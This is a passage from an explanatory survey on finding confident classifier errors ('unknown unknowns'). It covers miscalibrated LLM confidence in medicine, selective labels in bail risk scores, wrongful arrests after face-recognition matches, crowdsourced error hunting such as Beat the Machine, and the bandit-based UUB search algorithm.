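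*Performance of the Large Language Models* (2025) tested several models on 237 questions from the Chinese nursing licence exam, with confidence on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o got 71 questions wrong and gave 67 of those answers a confidence of 8 or more. It also gave 8 or more to 165 of its 166 right answers. A reviewer who read only the answers below 8 would have read five and caught four of the 71 errors. Gemini 2.0 Pro got 32 questions wrong, 30 of them with a confidence of 8 or more.

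Results on medical images and reports are no better. *Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's stated confidence averaged 91.1% on bone tumour X-rays, but its accuracy was 36.2%. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) tested models that explain radiology reports to patients. The correlation between stated certainty and accuracy was at most 0.12, and Grok's stated confidence was at its maximum for 69% of its answers. All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

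### Who supplies the true label in medicine

A search for confident errors needs an oracle to supply the true labels. Anyone who can read could label a film review, but an X-ray usually needs a radiologist, whose time is expensive and whose answer may be disputed.

Estimates of how many pneumothorax cases have chest drains differ, for example. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in their test set. Olesen and colleagues used labels from both radiologists and non-experts for the same public collection, and in those labels the figure was 49.5% for men and 42.8% for women. They warn about the discrepancy. A drain is a plastic tube that is visible on the film, so one might expect people to agree about it more easily than about a faint shadow.

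A dataset's labels may also be poor. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist rechecked some of them and found that only 60% of the films with degenerative joint disease had been labelled abnormal. A search that relied on those labels would report some correct answers as errors and miss some real errors.

In cancer screening, the most reliable label is the patient's later outcome, which can take years to learn. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) studied mammograms from a Norwegian hospital that AI models had scored as high risk but two radiologists had read as normal. To confirm that a woman had no cancer, the researchers required two further rounds of clear screening, with up to six years of follow-up. A search that uses each answer to choose its next query can't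 wait that long between queries, so it has to use old images with known outcomes, which may differ from the images the model is now given.

Knowing the outcome doesn't always settle whether a model made an error. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) studied 119 women in a Swiss programme whose cancers were found between two screenings. Radiologists who reviewed the earlier mammograms saw signs of cancer in 37 and nothing in the other 82. A model that classified those 82 as normal would have agreed with the radiologists but been wrong about the patients' outcomes. The number of unknown unknowns in such a pool therefore depends on whether the searcher judges errors by the outcome or by what radiologists can see in the mammogram.

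### Risk scores and the missing outcome

The standard example in criminal justice is COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Lakkaraju and colleagues cite it as a real-world black box whose users see neither the model nor its training data. They warn that undetected blind spots could lead to wrongful imprisonment or unintended racial bias. Bansal and Weld mention predicting reoffending more briefly, alongside medical diagnosis, as a safety-critical use. Neither paper examines COMPAS or shows that it has such a blind spot.

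A confident error in criminal justice would be hard to show. If a tool scores a defendant as high risk and a judge keeps that person in jail until trial, nobody will know whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions select which outcomes people can observe. Two papers formalised it in 2017, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). Lakkaraju was the first author of one of them.

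The size of the gap is easy to work out. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if a person would reoffend when released and 0 if not, and let $Z$ be 1 if the judge releases them and 0 if not. For people with the same recorded features $x$,

$$P(Y^*=1 \mid x) = P(Y^*=1 \mid x, Z=1)\,P(Z=1 \mid x) + P(Y^*=1 \mid x, Z=0)\,P(Z=0 \mid x).$$

Court records supply everything here except $P(Y^*=1 \mid x, Z=0)$, the rate at which detained people would have reoffended. If judges release 60% of a group and 30% of those released reoffend, the group's overall rate could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the detained would have reoffended, to 58%, if all of them would have. A score of 0.5 for this group might be far too high or slightly too low.

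*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains why detained people may differ from released people with the same recorded features. Judges probably act on information that never enters the data, such as how a defendant behaves in court. If they detain people for good reasons that are missing from the data, a risk estimate based only on those released will make the whole group look safer than it is.

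Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tested how much the missing outcomes matter, using 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. They predicted failure to appear in court, which has the same problem. Only 0.01% of defendants denied bail failed to appear, because jail staff brought them to court. A model trained on the uncorrected records would therefore predict that the defendants judges chose to detain were the most likely to appear if released.

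They compared five ways of handling such cases when training a model:

- keep the recorded outcome, as if everyone in detention would have turned up anyway;
- assume that everyone in detention would have failed to appear;
- leave these cases out;
- leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble the detained ones;
- fill in each missing outcome from the most similar released defendants.

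Each method relies on an assumption that nobody can verify. The choice of method changed the models' predictions considerably, sometimes more than switching to a different type of model did. But it made little difference to how well the models did on defendants whose outcomes were known. All the scores were between about 10 and 11.5, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. The models therefore predicted poorly with every method, and the known outcomes are almost no help in choosing one.

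Differences between judges can partly make up for the missing outcomes. When courts assign cases more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the people lenient judges release show what happens to some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea. It can't help with defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain. The 2018 paper proposes treating agreement among experts as evidence of the missing outcome, but if the judges share a prejudice, this method would treat that prejudice as a "true" label.

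The availability of labels for a search depends largely on the critical class. If the search is for dangerous people whom the tool scored as low risk, judges will have released most of the pool, and the court can eventually supply labels. Many of the labels don't exist when the search is for harmless people whom the tool scored as high risk. This second search is the one that concerns wrongful imprisonment, the harm that Lakkaraju and colleagues warn about.

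### A wrong forecast is not always a fault

Risk scores also differ from diagnoses in that they give the probability of a future event. A brain tumour is already a glioma or a meningioma when it is scanned, so one reliable label shows whether the model was wrong. But if a risk score is calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people who score 0.8 will not reoffend, so those 20 unknown unknowns are not evidence of a fault in the model.

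A judge who detained all 100 would still have jailed 20 people who posed no danger. But the remedy is to change how courts use a score of 0.8, since the score may need no correction.

A systematic blind spot is a group for which the probability itself is wrong, and detecting one takes many outcomes. Suppose 30 people with something in common each have a score of 0.8, so about 24 of them would be expected to reoffend. If only 15 do, the score is very probably too high for this group, because a result that low would occur less than once in 4,000 times if the score were correct. If the searcher has outcomes for only four of them and two reoffend, the proportion is the same, but a result that low would occur about 18% of the time by chance. A budget that would expose a blind spot in a cat-and-dog classifier could easily be too small here, even if every outcome were available.

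### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Criminal justice has documented cases of people who lost their freedom after an AI error. Police use face-recognition software that compares a suspect's picture with a database of faces and returns the closest matches. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, journalists and lawyers have linked the technology to more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years. Nobody knows how many other matches were wrong, so we can't calculate an error rate from this number.

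Several of the people arrested are now suing. The Florida man's lawsuit, filed in 2026, names several law enforcement agencies. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that Angela Lipps has a $10 million claim against the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026), Payne describes a man whose arrest by Jacksonville officers cost him $45,000 and separated him from his daughter for a time. Payne blames poor detective work as well as the software.

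These arrests are not clear examples of unknown unknowns. A high match score means that the software rated two faces as similar, which doesn't necessarily make it likely that they belong to one person. The safeguard also failed differently than in the hospital example, where confident errors never reach a person. In these arrests, a person received the match and was supposed to check it.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face-recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he was not at the bank at the time. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that his lawsuit alleges the detective relied on the match alone, although the department's policy allows officers to use matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the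 case, writing that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and that the detective does not have immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

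## Paying people to find the model's mistakes

One way to find confident errors before they do harm is to pay people to look for them. Attenberg and colleagues did this with a system called Beat the Machine, which they tried on the hate-speech filter described earlier and a filter for adult content. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, and asked them to submit the addresses of web pages that the classifier would get wrong.

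### Beat the Machine

In the first version, Attenberg and colleagues paid workers one cent for every five pages submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. Trusted judges decided what each page contained, which took from a few minutes to a few hours, so workers couldn't tell whether their approach was working.

The second version ran the classifier on each page immediately and showed the worker its answer. A worker who disagreed could submit the page for provisional points, which turned into money once a judge confirmed the error. This produced the wrong kind of error, because nearly all the pages that such a filter flags are harmless. Workers could easily find these false alarms and had little reason to look for hateful pages that the filter had passed. Some workers also cheated by submitting random pages and always claiming that the classifier was wrong.

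Attenberg and colleagues then split the job into two tasks, one for hateful pages that the classifier passed as harmless and one for harmless pages that it flagged. In the first task, the system could instantly reject any page that the classifier clearly marked as hateful. Workers could no longer earn money in that task by submitting false alarms, or by submitting correctly flagged pages and hoping that a careless judge would call them harmless.

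The last change tied workers' pay to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Workers earned the full 50 cents for an error made with confidence close to 1 and proportionally less for less confident errors, so an error at 0.75 would earn about 37 cents. They also got a small bonus for a page that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence, such as a hateful page that it rated only 60% likely to be hateful.

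This payment scheme is a utility function that scores each error by the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, so unknown unknowns earn more than near misses. But it scores every error separately, so the tenth page that exploits the same weakness earns as much as the first.

Attenberg and colleagues compared the workers' submissions with stratified sampling, the usual way to audit such a filter. They divided the range of scores from 0 to 1 into equal bands and drew the same number of pages from each. Since most pages score very low, this yields far more doubtful pages than plain random sampling would, and doubtful pages contain more errors. For adult content, 16% of the sampled pages were errors, against more than 25% of the pages that workers submitted. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%.

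The errors the workers found were also more serious. In a quarter of them, the classifier had labeled the page benign with 100% confidence, while most of the errors from stratified sampling were near misses. At these rates, a judge would confirm one error made with 100% confidence for about every 15 submissions.

The percentages don't count pages that workers tried and then dropped after seeing the classifier's answer. An auditor could also easily raise the error rate for stratified sampling by taking more pages from the bands where the classifier is unsure, but the extra errors would all be known unknowns. The share of highly confident errors is therefore better evidence for Beat the Machine than the overall error rate.

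### Did the errors form patterns?

Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the workers had found isolated errors or systematic failures. They trained a new model only on pages the workers had found, and held some of those pages back to test it. The model had to distinguish offensive pages that the classifier had missed from harmless pages that it had flagged. If the errors had nothing in common, learning from some of them wouldn't help with the rest. The new model did fairly well, and better than a model trained the same way on pages from stratified sampling. Each model did poorly on the other's pages, which suggests that the two methods find different kinds of error.

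This test is weaker than it looks, because the original classifier was wrong about every page in the workers' collection. A new model could get a perfect score just by reversing the old answers. The poor results across the two collections count against this explanation, since a reversed classifier should also have done well on the errors from stratified sampling. But workers' habits could also create a pattern. A worker who discovers that the filter misses insults written in an old-fashioned spelling can submit 20 such pages and get paid for each. That would be a real blind spot, but its share of the collection would reflect the payment scheme more than how common such pages are on the web.

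The payment seems to have stayed much the same in the 2015 journal version. In its abstract, reproduced in a University of Utah bibliography, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost again describe a reward proportional to the size of the model's error and mention no bonus for new kinds of error. They also say that several companies had deployed Beat the Machine on an industrial scale.

### Inputs that are missing from the pool

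A search of a fixed pool can only find errors already in it, whereas people can look elsewhere or invent new cases. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described a system for detecting misconduct in financial institutions. The data already included past cases, so the developers asked independent financial analysts to come up with kinds of misconduct that nobody had caught yet or might anticipate.

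The drawback is that workers choose pages they expect the classifier to get wrong, so an auditor cannot use their finds to estimate the total number of errors. Stratified sampling does allow an estimate. If 2 of 100 pages sampled from a band of 50,000 are errors, the whole band contains about 1,000.

The errors workers find can also mislead developers about which failures matter most. Attenberg and colleagues mention real cases of hate speech against dwarves and data miners, which is much rarer than racial hatred. Suppose workers submit 30 missed pages about dwarves and 10 about race, but in normal use the filter misses one page about dwarves a week and 500 about race. A developer who fixes the larger group first will prevent one error a week instead of 500. Frequency matters less to a developer worried about deliberate attacks, because an attacker can repeat a rare trick as often as it works.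 For ordinary use, though, a search needs some measure of how many expected inputs resemble each error. Bansal and Weld try to provide one with their coverage-based utility.

### Showing workers how the classifier decides

Workers in *Beat the Machine* had to guess what would confuse the classifier. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) gave workers a hint. Its method first looks for short rules that approximate how the classifier makes its confident predictions. If the critical class is "positive film review", one rule might be that a review containing "best" but not "bad" gets a confident "positive".

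The worker then sees a review from the search pool that fits the rule. If the review is actually negative, the worker reports it, and the search has found an unknown unknown. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it as a negative review that still fits the rule, for example by adding that the best part of the evening was the walk home. A worker who can't do this rejects the review. A bandit search chooses which rule to show next, balancing rules that have produced errors against rules that few workers have tried.

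This arrangement gets more out of each query. In an ordinary search, if the classifier is right about an example, paying for its label gives the searcher only information about where to look next. Here the worker has already read the review and can try to change it so that the classifier gets it wrong.

Vandenhof and Law tested the method with workers on Mechanical Turk and three collections of texts, using a simple classifier whose only input is which words a text contains. To make sure there were enough errors to find, they removed a cluster of similar texts from the training data. Each method earned one point for each unknown unknown it found, minus a fixed amount for each action a worker took. On this measure, their method beat the bandit search of Lakkaraju and colleagues by 67.5% on film reviews, 32.1% on food reviews and 68.5% on text messages.

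The bandit contributed little, since choosing the rules at random gave about the same result. On the food reviews and text messages, workers who saw a rule did much better than those who saw none. The rules did not help much on the film reviews, where they were only 60.7% precise. The classifier did not confidently predict positive for about four in ten of the film reviews that fitted a rule, so a worker could contradict the rule without fooling the classifier. Rules of a few words would probably describe a large neural network even less well.

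The comparison also favours the new method because the workers could write new examples, while the search by Lakkaraju and colleagues could find errors only in the pool. Substantial numbers of errors came from both the pool and the workers' own writing. The written ones have the same weakness as the finds in Beat the Machine, because a review written to break a rule may not resemble anything a customer would write.

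### Photographs, which workers cannot rewrite

Workers can turn a kind review into a harsh one in a minute, but few could produce a photograph that fools a classifier. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, consider it unrealistic to ask workers to produce such photographs, and argue that even finding them on the web is hard. They propose having people describe existing photographs instead.

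A classifier was trained on photographs of birds, zebras and trains, then tested on photographs that also included aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. It had no correct label for the last three, so it always got them wrong, often with high confidence. It labelled one aeroplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999.

Han and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing two measures of similarity. For each photograph that the classifier labelled with at least 0.65 confidence, they listed the most similar photographs according to the classifier's features, and again according to people's descriptions. An aeroplane might be closest to birds in one list and to other aeroplanes in the other. They added the 100 photographs whose lists agreed least to the training data, with labels taken from the descriptions, then retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

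When they added only photographs from the three missing classes, accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.83 by the fifth round. When they added suspicious photographs from all six classes, which doesn't require knowing which classes are missing, accuracy reached 0.82 by the tenth. However, errors on the original three classes became more common. When only photographs from the missing classes were added, these errors rose from 29 out of 508 photographs to 59 out of 526 after nine rounds, while errors on the missing classes fell from 529 out of 529 to 95 out of 520.

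Retraining also made the remaining errors easier to catch. At first, the classifier's average confidence was 0.785 when it was wrong about a missing class, but only 0.678 when it was wrong about a familiar one. This difference disappeared by the second round in the faster version and the ninth in the slower one, as many unknown unknowns became known unknowns, which are errors the classifier makes with low confidence.

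The version that used all six classes found more confident errors than either the bandit search of Lakkaraju and colleagues or the coverage-based search of Bansal and Weld, for the same number of selected photographs. But up to about 500 photographs, those chosen by the coverage-based search improved the retrained classifier more, because they were spread more evenly over the missing classes.

The comparison leaves out most of the human work. The other two searches need a label only for each photograph they select, but Han and colleagues' method needs descriptions of the whole test set before it selects any. They simulated the workers with five existing captions for each photograph, or about 5,000 captions in the first round to choose 100 photographs. The captions also tend to name the object, which is why the captions could supply the labels. Anyone who had paid for all of them could find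 many errors by checking each caption against the classifier's answer.

### Describing a whole group of errors

People can also save labels by describing what a group of errors has in common. In a 2020 version of Beat the Machine, which Han and colleagues summarise, Liu and colleagues had people look for patterns in the unknown unknowns, then used these patterns to train a second classifier to search for more errors of the same kind. Each pattern a person found could therefore apply to many inputs that nobody had read. Han and colleagues doubted that people could define such patterns for complex photographs.

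Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, had people do something similar with photographs of rooms. In one of their examples, a classifier labels a kitchen "conference room". One group of workers lists the microwave, oven, counter and sink as the objects that identify the room. Another looks at a map of the pixels that most influenced the classifier and names the objects there, a chair and the ceiling. Together, the answers explain the error as a failure to use the oven and other kitchen equipment.

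To limit the cost, the system groups similar photographs and asks workers about one representative of each group. If the classifier got the representative wrong, the system also flags the other photographs in the group that it classified with high confidence. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report that this improved detection by 31% over the best earlier methods, and that it found two to three times as many unknown unknowns as there were photographs annotated by people. These gains depend on similar photographs failing for the same reason, so a poor grouping would apply one worker's correct explanation to photographs that it doesn't fit.

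### A public contest

Google opened the search to the public with a contest called CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning). Aroyo and Paritosh announced that anyone could enter until 30 April 2021. Participants searched Open Images, a large public collection of labelled photographs, for examples that would fool image classifiers. Each entry paired a photograph with one of 24 target labels, and it scored points if human raters disagreed with the average score that several models gave to that label.

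The same photograph could count as a false alarm for one label and a miss for another. Participants were not allowed to doctor the photographs, because the organisers wanted errors that would occur in everyday use, on photographs that people could interpret reliably.

Averaging over several models rewards mistakes that many of them share. This suits the contest's aim of building harder test sets, but a company that wants to know where its own classifier fails would learn less from it, because an error made by only one model may barely change the average. Participants also had to choose from an existing collection, so they could not find inputs that no collection contains, which is the main advantage of Beat the Machine.

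### Turning errors into training data

If the model's owner is willing to retrain it, the errors people find can become training examples, most obviously by adding each one with its correct label. To get more training examples from each error, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) asked either people or a language model to explain the error and then write new examples, in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*.

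In one example from Lippmann and colleagues, a classifier meant to recognise a text's mood confidently labels a sad message "positive" after someone replaces "sad" with "dejected". A person or language model first proposes a cause that could apply to similar errors, such as trouble with less common words, then suggests a different weakness that might cause errors nobody has found yet. The person or model writes and labels new sentences for both ideas, and Lippmann and colleagues add these to the training data. The additions came to 2% of the original training set, or between 73 and 2,095 examples.

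They tested this on two classifiers, BERT (110 million parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion). The three tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same, and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. An error counted as confident if the classifier's confidence was 0.65 or above. The examples came from 168 people, paid $12 an hour, or from the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo.

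In their introduction, Lippmann and colleagues report that confident errors fell by 15.78% with the people's examples and 22.37% with the language model's. Their results section gives nearly equal falls of 21.68% and 23.43%. The two sections seem to differ because they average the results differently. Adding up the errors in all twelve combinations of task, classifier and test gives falls of 15.4% and 22.4%, close to the figures in the introduction, while giving each combination equal weight produces the figures in the results section. The average falls for each task, calculated from the paper's counts, are more informative than either pair.

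| Task | Correct labels added | People's examples | Language model's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning or not | 6% | 44% | 28% |
| Film reviews | 8% | 19% | 24% |
| Contains the answer or not | 10% | 3% | 19% |

People did best on the task of comparing two sentences and were almost no help on the question task, which several of them had not fully understood. In one combination on that task, their examples increased confident errors by 5%. Their average also depends heavily on one test of BERT, in which their examples cut confident errors from 952 to 418, while the language model's cut them to 851. Without that test, the equally weighted average reductions would be about 19% for people and 25% for the language model.

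Lippmann and colleagues counted confident errors after a program had altered the test texts by swapping words or changing letters to mislead the classifier. On the original sentence pairs, BERT made about 304 errors, confident or not, so at least two thirds of the 952 confident errors appeared only after the alterations. The results therefore mainly measure resistance to such tampering, and the effect on errors in ordinary use could be quite different.

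Confident errors can also become less common without the classifier getting those texts right. Lippmann and colleagues found that retraining lowered its confidence in its wrong answers generally, so some errors may just have dropped below 0.65. The lower confidence is still useful if somebody checks the answers the classifier is unsure about. Accuracy on the unaltered texts stayed within about one percentage point of the original.

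The language model was much cheaper, at $46 against $1,072 for the people. Neither figure includes the cost of finding the original errors, which came from a set of texts that already had true labels. The comparison is also dated, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations behind current models. Specialists might also notice much more than crowd workers about errors in their own field. Even so, the language model missed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference, and one crowd worker noticed it.

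## Bandit search over groups of similar inputs

Beat the Machine and its successors depend on people to think up a classifier's mistakes or describe them. Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted an algorithm to direct the search, so that people would only have to supply true labels. They published their method in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in February 2017 and called it the first algorithmic approach to the problem. It divides the search pool into groups of similar inputs, then queries one input at a time and returns more often to groups that have produced errors.

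### One point per error

The method uses a count-based utility with a deduction for the cost of labelling. If the searcher queries input $x_t$ at step $t$, and $c$ is the critical class, the utility of that query is

$$u(x_t) = \mathbb{1}[\,y_{x_t} \neq c\,] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}(x_t).$$

The first term is 1 if the true label shows that the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right. The cost is a number between 0 and 1, and the user chooses $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, to set how much the cost matters. The goal is to maximize the sum of these utilities over all $B$ queries.

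Lakkaraju and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.2 in their experiments and gave every photograph a cost of 1, so a query earned 0.8 points if it found an error and lost 0.2 if it found a correct answer. A search that finds $E$ errors in $B$ queries scores $E - 0.2B$. Every search uses the whole budget, so the deduction is always the same and scores differ only by the number of errors found.

For texts, the cost rose with length, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, because longer reviews take more time to read. The algorithm learns a text's cost only after querying it, so it can save reading time only by avoiding groups whose texts tend to be long.

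An error adds the same utility whether it is the first of its kind or the fiftieth. Bansal and Weld object that this utility ignores whether an error is new, how much of a blind spot the errors reveal and how common similar inputs are. But defining utility this way makes the search much simpler, because the value of a query doesn't depend on what the searcher has already found.

### Dividing the pool into groups

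If two inputs have similar features, and the classifier gives them the same label with similar confidence, it probably reached both labels in a similar way. An error on one is therefore a reason to suspect the other. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this idea to group inputs, in a step they call descriptive space partitioning.

Each group has a short description, or pattern, made up of one or more conditions on the features. A pattern for film reviews might be "contains *charming* and does not contain *dull*". A standard program for finding frequent combinations of features supplies a long list of candidate patterns. The algorithm chooses some of them so that every input in the pool fits at least one.

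To choose well, it gives each candidate pattern $q$ a weight, where a low weight is good:

$$g(q) = \big[\lambda_1 g_1(q) + \lambda_3 g_3(q) + \lambda_5 g_5(q)\big] - \big[\lambda_2 g_2(q) + \lambda_4 g_4(q)\big]$$

The numbers $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_5$ set the importance of the five terms.

| Term | What it measures | What the weight favours |
|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | total distance between the features of the pattern's inputs and their average | inputs that look alike |
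| $g_2$ | total distance between the features of the pattern's inputs and the averages of all other candidate patterns | groups that look different from one another |
| $g_3$ | total distance between the confidences of the pattern's inputs and their average | inputs with similar confidence |
| $g_4$ | total distance between the confidences of the pattern's inputs and the averages of all other candidate patterns | groups that differ in confidence |
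| $g_5$ | number of conditions in the pattern | short descriptions |

The algorithm looks for the set of patterns that covers the whole pool with the smallest total weight. Both $g_2$ and $g_4$ compare a pattern with every candidate, including those the algorithm never selects, so each weight is fixed before selection begins. This makes the task exactly a weighted set cover problem.

Weighted set cover is NP-hard, meaning that no known fast method always finds the best solution, so Lakkaraju and colleagues use a greedy method. At each step, it selects the pattern that covers the most uncovered inputs per unit of weight. Suppose pattern A covers 60 inputs with a weight of 30, and pattern B covers 50 with a weight of 20. The ratios are 2 and 2.5, so the algorithm selects B. If 20 of A's inputs also fit B, A has only 40 uncovered inputs left, and its ratio drops to 1.33. The algorithm repeats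 this until every input is covered, then assigns each input that fits several selected patterns to the one whose average is nearest.

The total weight of a greedy solution is at most about $\ln N$ times the smallest possible, where $N$ is the number of inputs in the pool. This guarantee is loose, since $\ln N$ is 6.9 for 1,000 inputs. It also covers only the weight, and a low weight doesn't ensure that the errors are grouped together.

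The guarantee also requires positive weights. The formula subtracts two of its terms, so a pattern whose inputs are very unlike the rest of the pool can have a negative weight. Its ratio would then be negative too, and the greedy method would choose this desirable pattern after all those with positive weights. $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ must therefore be small enough to keep every weight positive.

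Lakkaraju and colleagues chose the five $\lambda$ values to minimize the total weight on a sample of 5% of the test inputs that the classifier had assigned to the critical class. This requires no queries, since the formula uses only features and confidence. But larger values of $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ always reduce the total, so the result depends heavily on the range of values searched.

### Slot machines and regret

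The groups differ in how many errors they contain, and the searcher doesn't know which are the worst and must use queries to find out. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay out at different rates.

With each coin, the gambler learns about only one machine. A gambler who tries every machine once and then stays with the best may have picked one that was merely lucky, but continuing to try them all wastes coins on bad machines. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the problem was first applied to medical trials, in which doctors want to learn which treatment works best while giving the worse ones to as few patients as possible. A news website choosing a headline for each visitor faces the same problem.

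In the search for unknown unknowns, each group of inputs is like a slot machine, or "arm". Querying a random input from the group is playing the machine, and the utility of the query is the payout.

The usual measure of performance is regret, the difference between what the searcher earned on average and what the best arm would have paid over the same number of rounds. If $\mu(a)$ is the average reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ is the highest average reward of any arm and $a_t$ is the arm played in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

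$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Suppose 60% of the inputs in one very large group are errors, and 40% of those in another are. If the searcher makes 30 of 100 queries in the second group, the regret is $30 \times 0.2 = 6$ errors.

A popular way to keep regret low is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward so far, and plays the arm with the highest total:

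$$\bar{u}_t(i) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_t(i)}}$$

Here $\bar{u}_t(i)$ is the average reward from arm $i$ up to round $t$, and $N_t(i)$ is the number of times the searcher has played it. The bonus for an arm shrinks as the searcher plays it more.

Suppose that, after 12 queries, group A has produced 5 errors in 10 queries and group B none in 2. Ignoring the labelling cost, A's score is $0.50 + 0.70 = 1.20$ and B's is $0 + 1.58 = 1.58$. The next query goes to B, because two queries without an error are weak evidence that a group is safe. After 30 queries, with 10 errors in 20 queries for A and none in 10 for B, the scores are 1.08 and 0.82, and the search returns to A. A group scores high if its queries have often found errors or if it has had few queries, and both are good reasons to query it.

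*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002) credits Lai and Robbins with showing that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. It proves that simple rules achieve this rate whenever the rewards stay within fixed limits. This growth is slow, since the logarithm only doubles between 100 rounds and 10,000.

### Rewards that change as a group runs out

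These results assume that an arm's average reward never changes. That is true of a slot machine, which pays out at the same rate however often people play it, but not of a group of photographs. The searcher removes each photograph after querying it, to avoid requesting the same label twice, so the proportion of errors among the remaining photographs can change. If a group of 20 contains 8 errors and the first five queries find 4 of them, the proportion drops from 40% to 27%.

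Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, studied arms whose rewards change suddenly at unknown times. They proved that any rule with logarithmic regret under fixed rewards does badly when rewards change this way, with regret of order at least $T / \log T$. Such a rule plays the poor arms so rarely that it can take a long time to detect that one of them has become the best.

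Garivier and Moulines analysed two remedies. Sliding-window UCB calculates its averages from only the most recent plays. Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári had proposed earlier, uses all the plays but multiplies a reward received $k$ rounds ago by $\beta^k$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. They showed that no rule can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ when rewards change like this, and that both remedies come within a logarithmic factor of that limit.

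Neither remedy fits the search for unknown unknowns very well. In Garivier and Moulines' problem, an arm's rewards can change while the player is using another arm, so old results become unreliable with time. A group of photographs changes only when the searcher draws from it, but discounted UCB still reduces the weight of the group's past results with every query. With $\beta$ at 0.8, a reward earned 20 queries ago has a weight of only about 1%, even if the searcher hasn't drawn from the group since. The searcher also knows exactly how many inputs each group has left, which Garivier and Moulines' player doesn't.

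Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore replaced the discount for time with a discount for depletion. They call the resulting algorithm Bandit for Unknown Unknowns, or UUB. The weight of a reward is the number of inputs left in the group now, divided by the number left just after the query that earned the reward. If group $i$ started with $n_i$ inputs and the searcher had queried $m_i(t)$ of them by step $t$, a reward from step $j$ has the weight

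$$\vartheta^i_{j,t} = \frac{n_i - m_i(t)}{n_i - m_i(j)}.$$

After five queries, a group of 20 inputs has 15 left. It had 19 left after the first query, so the first reward now has a weight of 15/19, or 0.79. The next three rewards have weights of 15/18, 15/17 and 15/16, and the latest has a weight of 1. If the searcher spends the next 100 queries on other groups, these weights don't change.

The rest of the algorithm follows UCB, with weighted counts in place of ordinary ones. The first $K$ queries take one input from each of the $K$ groups. After that, the algorithm queries a random input from the group with the highest value of

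$$\frac{\sum_j \vartheta^i_{j,t}\, u(x_j)}{N_t(i)} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln \sum_k N_t(k)}{N_t(i)}}, \qquad N_t(i) = \sum_j \vartheta^i_{j,t},$$

where the sums over $j$ run over the queries made in group $i$. In the example, $N_t(i)$ is 4.44 instead of 5. UUB has no discount factor for the user to choose, which is a practical advantage over discounted UCB.

The case for weighting recent answers more heavily is weaker than it looks, because the algorithm draws inputs from a group at random, so the order of the answers carries no information about the inputs that remain. If three of the first five answers from a group of 20 were errors, the best estimate for the other 15 inputs is the same whether the errors came first or last. UUB's weighted average, ignoring costs, is 0.56 if the errors came first and 0.63 if they came last. If all five were errors, which depletes the group's errors fastest,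 the weighted average is 1, the same as the ordinary average, so the weighting doesn't correct for the depletion.

The discount also affects the uncertainty bonus. In a group of 20, the weighted count $N_t(i)$ rises to about 7 after ten queries, then falls to 3.5 after 19. The bonus for a group with one input left is therefore about as large as if the searcher had queried it only three or four times, which pushes the search to finish nearly empty groups. Any advantage of UUB over ordinary UCB may come from this larger bonus instead of from better estimates, and only experiments can show whether the larger bonus helps.

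### Four biased datasets

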